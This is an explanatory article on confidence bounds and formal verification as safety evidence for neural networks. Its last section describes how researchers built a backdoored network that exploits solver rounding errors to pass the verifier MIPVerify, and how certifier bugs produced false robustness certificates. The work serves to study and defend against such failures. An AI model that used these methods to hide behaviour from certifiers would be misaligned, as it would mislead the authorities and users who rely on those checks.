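# Confidence intervals and formal proofs as safety evidence for machine-learning systems

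## What a proof claims and what a confidence interval claims

Developers use two main kinds of quantitative evidence to argue that a machine-learning system is safe enough for a given use. In formal verification, engineers prove by computation that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The specification is the precise statement of the property, including the inputs it covers. In statistical testing, engineers run the system on a sample of inputs, count the failures and compute an upper bound on the failure rate, which is the probability that the system fails on an input from a stated distribution. The bound comes with a confidence level, often 95%. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists both among the formal guarantees available for AI systems, but notes that worst-case proofs are hard to obtain for large systems and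 that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events.

### Two claims about one classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Suppose that such a network labels a photograph x correctly, and that its developer wants to show that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, will not change the label. The developer can make either of two claims:

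1. No perturbation of x up to size ε changes the label.
2. A random perturbation of x up to size ε changes the label with probability at most δ, at confidence 1 − α.

The perturbation size ε is the largest change that the claim covers. For images, researchers often measure it by the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets every pixel shift by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Write f for the network and B(x, ε) for the "ball" around x, meaning all images within ε of it. The first claim is local robustness:

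f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε)

One image in the ball with a different label would refute this claim. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, and *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification methods for neural networks, defines the term this way.

The second claim needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution D over the ball, which fixes how likely each perturbation is:

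Pr[f(x′) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, where x′ is a random draw from D

The probability on the left is the probabilistic robustness of the network at x, and δ is the tolerated failure rate. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets the probability as a long-run frequency, the share of perturbations that would leave the label unchanged in an infinite sequence of independent draws. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes the worst-case question of whether the ball contains any adversarial examples from the probabilistic question of what proportion of the ball they make up.

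Published definitions differ in details that change the numbers. Some compare the new label with the network's original label, as above, and others with the true one. The choice matters for pictures that the network mislabels from the start, since it may keep giving the same wrong label when the picture changes. *RoMA* (2021), a method for measuring robustness by sampling, counts a wrong label as a failure only if the network's confidence score for that label reaches a threshold. (That score is an output of the network and is unrelated to the confidence level 1 − α.) Definitions also differ in the set of changes they cover. *PRoA* (2022) states both the deterministic and the probabilistic property for parameterized transformations of the whole image, such as rotation, instead of a ball of pixel changes.

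Both claims concern one photograph. To make a claim about a whole system, a developer has to average over the pictures it will receive. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposed an early property of this wider kind, intended for settings without an attacker. The property bounds the probability that the network treats two nearby inputs inconsistently when the pair is drawn at random from the input distribution.

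Local robustness implies probabilistic robustness, because if nothing in the ball changes the label, a random draw cannot change it, whatever D is. Probabilistic robustness does not imply local robustness, and in practice the gap between them can be wide. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a standard ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 94.85% of the undisturbed test pictures correctly. Under AutoAttack, a suite of programs that search for adversarial examples, its accuracy fell to 0%. Under uniform random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, the pictures it had classified correctly kept their label 97.64% of the time on average.

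When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images with uniform random noise, its average robustness to that noise rose to 99.12%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero. Adversarial training, which uses perturbations chosen to cause errors, gave 99.63% under noise and 46.34% under attack, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 83.83%.

Which claim a developer needs therefore depends largely on where the perturbations come from. An attacker searches the ball for the worst point rather than sampling it at random, so high probabilistic robustness offers little protection. For benign perturbations such as dust and sensor noise, Zhao argues that it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold and often unnecessary to insist on zero. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on choosing D well.

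### The bound from tests without a failure

A proof of local robustness requires a computation that becomes very hard as networks grow. For the probabilistic claim, a tester needs only to run the network many times. Suppose that the tester draws n independent perturbations from D and that the label survives all of them. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For any p above δ, this is smaller than (1 − δ)^n. The tester therefore picks n so that

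(1 − δ)^n ≤ α

A network with a failure rate above δ then has a chance of at most α of getting through the whole test without a failure. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − δ)). For small δ the denominator is very nearly δ, so that

n ≥ ln(1/α) / δ, approximately

The approximation is conservative because −ln(1 − δ) is always slightly larger than δ. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996, or about 3. Solving for δ gives the rule of three, which says that after n independent tests without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 3,000 failure-free tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

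The rule is familiar in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They described it as valid for n above 30 and attributed the formula to the statistician Hanley. They warned that a complication rate of zero in a finite series does not mean a risk of zero.

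The exact inequality gives the following numbers of tests, all without a failure:

| Tolerated failure rate δ | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

The number of tests needed depends much more on the failure-rate bound δ than on the confidence level. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the number of tests by about 2.3, while dividing δ by ten multiplies it by ten. A bound of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million tests without a failure.

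A record with no failures can also be too short to show whether the risk is low. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The agent it replaces caused serious reactions in about 1.5 patients per 1,000, while the new one had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The record is therefore consistent with the new agent being much safer or much more dangerous than the old one.

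### When failures occur

Once a test produces failures, the tester needs a more general formula. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, after the statisticians who published it in 1934. Suppose that x of n independent tests fail. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the two limits as the solutions of two equations. The upper limit p_U solves

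Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p_U^k · (1 − p_U)^(n − k) = α/2

and the lower limit p_L solves

Σ (from k = x to n) C(n, k) · p_L^k · (1 − p_L)^(n − k) = α/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. The upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of x or fewer failures is α/2. The lower limit is the failure rate at which the probability of x or more failures is α/2.

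Park and Leemis work out an example with three events in ten trials. The observed rate is 30%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 6.67% to 65.2%, so ten trials evidently establish very little. The Wilson interval, an approximate method, gives 10.8% to 60.3% on the same data, and the textbook Wald interval gives 1.6% to 58.4%.

The exact interval is wider than Wilson's because its true coverage never falls below 1 − α, whereas approximate methods can fall short of that level. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulatory authorities require exact intervals because of this guarantee. The paper also considers exact methods reasonable when the binomial model is known to be accurate, as it often is. That model treats the tests as independent trials with one fixed failure probability. Random noise from a computer's number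 generator fits it well, but consecutive frames from a car's camera do not, because a network that fails on one frame usually fails on neighbouring frames too.

Published bounds can differ because the two-sided interval splits α between its ends, while the rule of three puts all of α on the upper end. With no failures, the two-sided interval's upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which for 3,000 tests at 95% is 0.123%, compared with 0.100% from the rule of three. Using the rule of three is legitimate when nobody needs a lower limit, as in most safety claims, provided the tester decides to use it beforehand.

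With the same one-sided convention, one failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound from 0.100% to 0.158%, and three failures raise it to about 0.26%. A developer who wants to claim 0.1% and still allow for one failure has to plan for roughly 4,750 tests from the start. Adding tests only after a failure changes the procedure, so the stated confidence level no longer follows from the formula.

### What the confidence level means

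Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, defined the confidence coefficient as the percentage of cases in which limits computed from repeated samples enclose the true proportion. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the general theory of confidence intervals in the same decade, also treated the confidence level as a property of the procedure. The true failure rate is fixed, but the sample is random, and so are the limits computed from it. An exact 95% procedure produces limits that enclose the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever that rate is.

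A 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound over many repetitions, not the probability that one particular bound is correct. If 1,000 laboratories each test the same network on 3,000 fresh perturbations, and its true failure rate is slightly above 0.1%, about 50 of them will see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.1%, which is too low. If the true rate is 0.2%, only two or three will make that mistake. In both cases at least 95% of the laboratories avoid the error, as the procedure guarantees, but every laboratory that reports 0.1% is wrong.

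Bayesian statisticians do compute a probability of that kind. They start with a prior distribution, which expresses what they believe about the failure rate before the test, and use Bayes' theorem to update it with the test results. A 95% credible interval contains the failure rate with 95% probability, given the data and the prior. The analyst can therefore make a direct statement about the system being tested, but must defend the prior.

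A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, yields an upper bound of about 3/(n + 1), which is again 1.8% for the contrast agent. Winkler and colleagues also tried a prior based on experience with the old agent, with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk lies below 0.75%. With the same 167 patients, the upper bound fell to 0.11%. Most of that sixteenfold difference comes from the prior. Choosing a prior meant to express ignorance does not solve the problem. With ten clean trials, symmetric priors that statisticians describe as noninformative gave upper bounds from nearly zero to 23.8%.

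Winkler and colleagues also show why an upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. An experimental screening test for metabolic disorders in newborns had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives when the daughter of one of the three researchers tested positive. The disorder affected about one child in 250,000. With the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, her probability of having the disorder was below 2%, but with the mean of their Bayesian posterior, one in 14,000, it was 5.3%. The cautiously high false-positive rate made the danger to the child look smaller. The same can happen when engineers use a component's upper bound in a larger calculation without checking whether a higher value is the cautious choice.

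### Three separate doubts

A reader who accepts the arithmetic behind "at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence" can still have three reasons to doubt that the classifier is safe: a 0.1% failure rate may be too high, the true rate may exceed the bound because of sampling error, and the assumptions behind the bound may be false. These doubts call for different remedies, and it is easy to reduce one while believing that this reduces another.

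The parameter δ limits the failure rate. If the true rate is 0.1% and the network processes a million disturbed pictures a day, it will mislabel about 1,000 of them. Only a better network will lower that number, however much more testing is done. A proof of local robustness shows that the rate is zero for the inputs it covers.

Sampling error is the possibility that the tester had a lucky sample. α limits it, and more tests reduce it. A sound proof method never declares a false property true within its own model of the system. It involves no sampling, so it has no sampling error. Empirical work often leaves sampling error unstated. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per picture, and one of their measures is the share of pictures whose probabilistic robustness is at least 99%. For a single picture, 100 draws without a failure give an upper 95% bound of 3% on the failure rate, and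 a bound of 1% would require 299 such draws. Their measure is a reasonable way to rank training methods, but it does not certify any individual picture at the 1% level. Zhao similarly says that anyone who uses a component's estimate in a reliability claim for a complete system must include the estimate's uncertainty in the calculation.

Neither claim includes a term for doubt about its assumptions. For the classifier, these include the size and shape of the ball, the independence of the tests and the distribution D. The choice of D can matter a great deal. On the same pictures and at the same noise radius of 0.1, the standard network in *PRBench* kept its label 61.65% of the time under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.24% under Laplace noise. More samples would have made each figure more precise but would not have shown which kind of noise a real camera produces. *Non-Parametric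 Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) notes that leading methods assume a noise distribution in advance, although practitioners rarely know it, and proposes learning from data the least favourable distribution within an admissible set. If that set contained every distribution on the ball, the method would amount to checking the first claim, because if an adversarial example exists, one of those distributions puts all its weight on it.

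A proof also rests on assumptions, though it does not need D. *Science of Safe AI* notes that robustness research often restricts attackers to small pixel-by-pixel changes, while disturbances in practice come from rain, fog or deliberate alterations to the scene. A picture taken in fog may lie far outside B(x, ε), where a proof of local robustness does not apply. The residual risk, the chance of harm that remains after someone accepts the evidence, therefore includes more than δ and α, and it can be above zero even when δ is zero.

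Three terms from statistics and reliability engineering help to identify where this kind of doubt comes from. The first, the sampling frame, is the set from which the tester actually draws test inputs. For the second claim, it is the ball around x, and a random-number generator can draw from every part of that ball. For a claim about road scenes, it may be an archive of recordings from one city.

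The operational profile is the distribution of inputs and conditions that the system encounters in use. Zhao holds that a test should sample both its clean images and its perturbations to reflect this profile.

A convenience sample consists of test items that the tester chose because they were at hand, with no known chance of selection from the population of interest. The formula 3/n assumes independent draws from the distribution the claim is about, so the number it gives for a convenience sample can be badly biased.

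## What formal verification of a neural network proves

A proof of local robustness must hold for every image within ε of the original, which is too many for any computer to test one by one. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, therefore works with whole sets of inputs. It can do this because a trained network is a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

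A ReLU neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. In either state it computes a linear function. If no neuron changes state anywhere in the input set, the whole network is linear on that set, and its largest and smallest outputs are easy to find. Verification is hard because many neurons are active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others.

### A proof by hand

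Take a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the system raises an alarm when y exceeds 0.6, and its developer wants to prove that no x between −1 and 1 triggers the alarm. This is a local robustness claim about the point x = 0, with ε = 1.

Interval bound propagation pushes the range of the input through the network one operation at a time:

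- x lies in [−1, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 1].
- 2x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1].
- y is h₁ − h₂, so y lies in [−1, 1].

The upper bound of 1 is above 0.6, so the calculation neither proves nor refutes the claim. No input gives y = 1, because that would require both h₁ = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and h₂ = 0, which happens only when x is at most 0.5. The interval calculation allows this combination because it does not account for both neurons depending on the same x.

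Splitting on the second neuron recovers part of that information. The neuron changes state at x = 0.5, which leaves two cases:

1. The neuron is inactive. Then x is at most 0.5, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.5.
2. The neuron is active. Then x lies between 0.5 and 1, so the first neuron is active as well. The network reduces to y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5.

The two cases cover every input, and y stays below 0.6 in both, which completes the proof. Splitting on the first neuron instead would have left an interval bound of 1 in its active case, and the developer would have needed a second split.

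With an alarm threshold of 0.4, the same steps would have ended in a counterexample at x = 0.5, where the network outputs 0.5. Anyone can check this by running the network once. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may stop without an answer.

### From two neurons to many

The hand proof is a small case of branch and bound, which computes a bound on the output, splits the problem where the bound is too loose, and repeats on each part. With n undecided neurons, there are up to 2^n combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. In practice, the remedy is to compute tighter bounds, which reduces the number of splits needed.

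Linear bound propagation does this by enclosing each ReLU between sloping lines instead of constants. In the example, h₁ never rises above (x + 1)/2 on the interval from −1 to 1, and h₂ never falls below s(2x − 1) for any slope s between 0 and 1. Together these give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − s(2x − 1)

With s = 0 the bound reaches 1, no better than before. With s = 1/4 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 0.75 everywhere. No other slope gives a tighter bound, so linear bounds improve on intervals here but still need a split to get below 0.6. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, automates both steps. It adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, adds the constraint from each split to the bound calculation, and runs the calculation on graphics processors.

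In solver-based search, the engineer writes the network, the input range and the violation of the property (here y > 0.6) as constraints, and a solver looks for numbers that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, is fast in practice, but it can't handle a ReLU directly because a ReLU is not linear. Encoding every ReLU as an either-or choice brings back the 2^n cases.

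### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method to handle ReLUs directly. Its solver lets the input and output of a ReLU temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits on a neuron only after five repairs have failed to resolve its violation. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

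The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes and were exploring replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

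Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. The table gives seven of them in simplified form.

| Situation and required behaviour | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold | 41 proofs, 4 time-outs | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
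| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 proofs for each version | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proof | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 time-out | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 counterexample | 11 hours |

One of the remaining properties, about consistent advice in a single region, took 50 hours to check on one network. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The researchers later accepted this behaviour, which means the property was too strict.

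They also tested local robustness at five arbitrary input points of one network. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds for a perturbation size of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1, because a larger input set usually leaves more neurons undecided. For another, the solver proved robustness for 0.025 but found a counterexample for 0.05.

Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If these were independent draws from the right distribution and none ended in failure, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at about two in a million.

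Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Problems in this class have solutions that are quick to check, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron evaluates a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

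1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each clause, the result is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 if all three are false. The results for n clauses add up to n only when every clause is true. Another gadget keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that settled all such networks quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This applies to the worst case, and many particular networks allow fast proofs, but it does make a general solution through better engineering unlikely. A counterexample is also easier for an outsider to check than a proof. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, whereas the 41 proofs in the table's first row rest on about 1.5 million case splits.

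### What current verifiers can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances on 553 networks, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. A team at Stony Brook University took second place with Vibecheck, which it built in two months with an AI programming assistant.

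In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The original attempts had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished. Part of the gain comes from hardware, but the methods have also changed, and the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The next table gives results for α,β-CROWN, which won again in 2025. Parameters are the weights and constants learned during training.

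| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
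| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends only partly on its number of parameters. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and the tool settled all 21 instances. The CIFAR-100 networks are much smaller, but every pixel can change, and the tool left 35.5% of the instances unsettled after 100 seconds each.

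Counterexamples count as solutions, so a high solved share does not mean that the networks are safe. The tool solved 85% of the CORA instances, mostly by showing that the property was false. The CIFAR-100 share is also hard to generalise to ordinary pictures, because the benchmark's organisers had removed the instances that a simpler method could prove.

An unsolved instance is not evidence of a fault in the network. The Relusplitter benchmark, for example, rewrites a network so that it is harder to verify but computes exactly the same function.

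Statistical claims can easily become mixed with proofs, as a 2025 competition result suggests. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 instances as verified and took first place. But another tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 29 instances, so the two tools' results conflict on at least 19. When the organisers rescored the competition with a small tolerance for rounding, they counted 19 of NNV's results as incorrect. The conflict may have arisen because NNV can use a sampling-based method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

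Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are even harder to verify because their attention mechanism adds other nonlinear operations to the ReLUs. The competition includes two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. The property to verify is local robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, with a time limit of 100 seconds per instance. Large language models have billions of parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as these transformers.

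In the sentence benchmark, safeNLP, a language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier labels that list. The benchmark generates rewordings of the sentence and draws the smallest box that contains their lists. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the same label throughout the box. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT itself or any rewording whose list falls outside the box.

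Several groups are trying to extend these methods. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, work on tighter analysis of transformers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) takes two techniques that developers use to spread large models over many processors and applies them to verifiers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that efforts to verify language models still rely mainly on probing and testing. It proposes translating transformers into weighted automata, a classical type of state machine with numerical weights. Its algorithm for deciding whether two models define the same distribution is statistical and works up to a tolerance. None of these papers comes close to a proof about a language model of the size that companies deploy.

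### What a positive answer covers

A successful proof shows that a particular network satisfies a specified property for every input in a specified set. Within those narrow limits, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the network perfectly.

The proof applies to one set of weights. Retraining or compressing the network produces a different function, which needs its own proof. For the same reason, verifying ACAS Xu meant checking each general property separately on dozens of networks. The proof also assumes that the verifier has no bugs and that rounding in the deployed system does not change the result.

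The set of inputs that a proof covers can be extremely small. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier keeps its label when the camera moves by amounts such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the benchmark's 100 instances. Those proofs do not apply to a camera that shakes by one millimetre.

The proven property usually captures only part of what the developer cares about. The proof that ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead does not show that the turn it advises will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work because the answer also depends on how both aircraft move.

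Some requirements translate well into formulas. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the example of a network that must ignore sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs. Nobody has a formula for whether a picture shows a pedestrian, so researchers studying image classifiers use local robustness instead. A network can be locally robust everywhere and still be useless, for example if it gives every picture the same label.

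### Certified accuracy as a sample mean

To guard against such useless networks, researchers combine robustness with correctness. Certified accuracy at a perturbation size ε is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier also proves local robustness. For N test images, let cᵢ be 1 if image i meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. Then

certified accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

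Every 1 in the sum rests on a proof, but the average is a sample mean. Developers use it to estimate the probability that a new picture from the same source would meet both conditions, and this estimate has sampling error like any other. If 60 of 100 test images qualify, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 49.7% to 69.7%. With 600 of 1,000, it narrows to about 57% to 63%. Both intervals assume that the test images are independent draws from the population of interest, an assumption that no verifier checks. (In randomized smoothing, which also reports certified accuracy, even the certificate for a single image is statistical.)

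Unsolved instances add a separate uncertainty. Among the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 100 and refuted it for 29, so the share for which it holds is between 50% and 85.5%. This range bounds the share among these 200 instances and is not a confidence interval. Running the verifier longer could narrow the range, but it would not make the instances more representative. Nor would a larger test set resolve the 71 unsolved instances.

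A certified accuracy of 60% also does not show which pictures are safe once the system is in use, because almost every new picture will lie outside the balls around the test images. An operator could run the verifier on each new picture, but this can take up to 100 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for a moving car. The check would also show only that the network's label is stable, since the correct label of a new picture is unknown.

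The ACAS Xu proofs don't need such an average, because an engineer can describe "intruder directly ahead" as ranges of five numbers and the verifier covers every input in those ranges at once. Photographs of roads or patients have no comparable description, so the developer has to choose examples, and the strength of the overall claim depends on how the developer chose them.

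## Proved properties that failed in running systems

A verifier analyses a mathematical description of a network, not the program that runs on the chip. Researchers have documented running systems that violated a property despite an accepted proof. The causes were rounding, bugs in the verification tool, omissions in the specification, and surroundings that did not behave as the proof assumed.

### Rounding errors

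Most verifiers treat the numbers in a network as real numbers with unlimited precision. But computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every operation.

A proved property can fail when a computer rounds numbers. For example, a network might compute the score for label A by adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, while the rival label B has a score of 1.00. In real arithmetic A scores 1.008, so a proof that A beats B is correct. But a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds from left to right rounds 1.004 to 1.00, adds 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. The labels tie, so the proved property fails. If the computer added the two small numbers first, it would get 1.008 and round that to 1.01, and A would win.

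Computers keep about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision, so each rounding error is tiny. But a network performs millions of operations, and different software adds the terms in different orders. Errors can also be large when numbers of very different sizes are added or subtracted. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. In double precision, the result is 0 if the computer works from left to right and 2,020 if it does the subtraction first.

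Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for pictures on which floating-point errors make a network contradict a proof of robustness. They trained small, attack-resistant networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a commercial solver. They randomly chose 32 test pictures from each collection for which the verifier had proved robustness. They adjusted each picture's brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched the surrounding ball for a picture that the running network would label differently. They repeated the search for five implementations of the same network in PyTorch, a standard software library. Two ran on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors.

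The search succeeded in 82 of 320 combinations of picture and implementation, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST. One fast graphics routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. The weights were the same throughout, so whether a proof holds can depend on the routine used.

Jia and Rinard had moved every picture to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the share of 82 in 320 does not estimate how often ordinary proofs fail. Rounding error would have to be much larger to invalidate the proof for a picture with a comfortable margin. But an attacker who can choose the picture can also move it to that edge.

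Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the adjusted ones, all of which MIPVerify had accepted. CROWN's looser bounds acted as a safety margin, but that margin was not enough when they designed the network as well as the input. CROWN accepted their network as robust, and they found adversarial examples for it in all five implementations.

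Zombori and colleagues studied this second situation in more depth. They considered a dishonest developer who submits a network to a certifying authority. The network contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. They designed the network so that a rounding error in the solver made the hidden part look permanently inactive. They ran the verifier MIPVerify with three solvers on 8,500 variants of a small network, and it wrongly passed every variant with every solver.

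Zombori and colleagues then added the mechanism to a published MNIST classifier. MIPVerify reported an adversarial error of 4.38% for the altered network, the same as for the original. Adversarial error is the share of test pictures for which some permitted change leads to a wrong label. The altered network's true adversarial error was 100%, and the failures were not limited to pictures that had only narrowly passed verification.

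Verifiers based on bound propagation can avoid this solver error. But even a verifier that makes no rounding errors of its own can pass a dangerous network if it analyses the full-precision version and the deployed version rounds its calculations. A designer can exploit this difference by building a network that labels inputs correctly in theory and in ordinary use, but changes those labels only in one chosen computing environment.

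### Bugs in verification tools

Other false certificates come from plain programming mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two in a published program that certifies the outputs of image classifiers. The program relies on a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the gap between two labels' scores can change as the picture changes. Let y_j be the winning score, y_i the score of another label and L_ij the bound for that pair. The label cannot change within distance ε if, for every other label i,

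y_j − y_i > ε · L_ij

For example, with a gap of 2 and a bound of 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. Distance here is Euclidean (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes), so these values of ε are not comparable with the per-pixel values used so far. If the program underestimates L_ij, it certifies labels that can change.

The program added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and this bug pushed the estimate far too low for networks with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues prepared a digit classifier to exploit it. The program certified 98.42% of 10,000 test pictures as correctly labelled and robust at a distance of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples at that distance for 8,682 of the certified pictures.

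The other bug made the program certify any output in which all labels had the same score, at any perturbation size, even though a tiny change can break a tie. A third flaw came from rounding, which made the program compute a Lipschitz bound of zero for extremely small weights and certify everything.

Tools for formal proof have had similar problems. Jia and Rinard mention that earlier researchers had seen MIPVerify and Reluplex occasionally give wrong answers on large benchmarks. Reluplex, the solver used for the ACAS Xu proofs, used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so those proofs had no guarantee against rounding errors in the solver. This does not show that any of them was wrong.

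Tools in the yearly competition VNN-COMP have also given wrong answers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a table of incorrect results and missing counterexamples, and the tool NNV gave incorrect results in 2025. Nobody knows the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. They therefore discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the recorded errors are a minimum. Under the scoring rules, a tool that is wrong 5% of the time still gains points.

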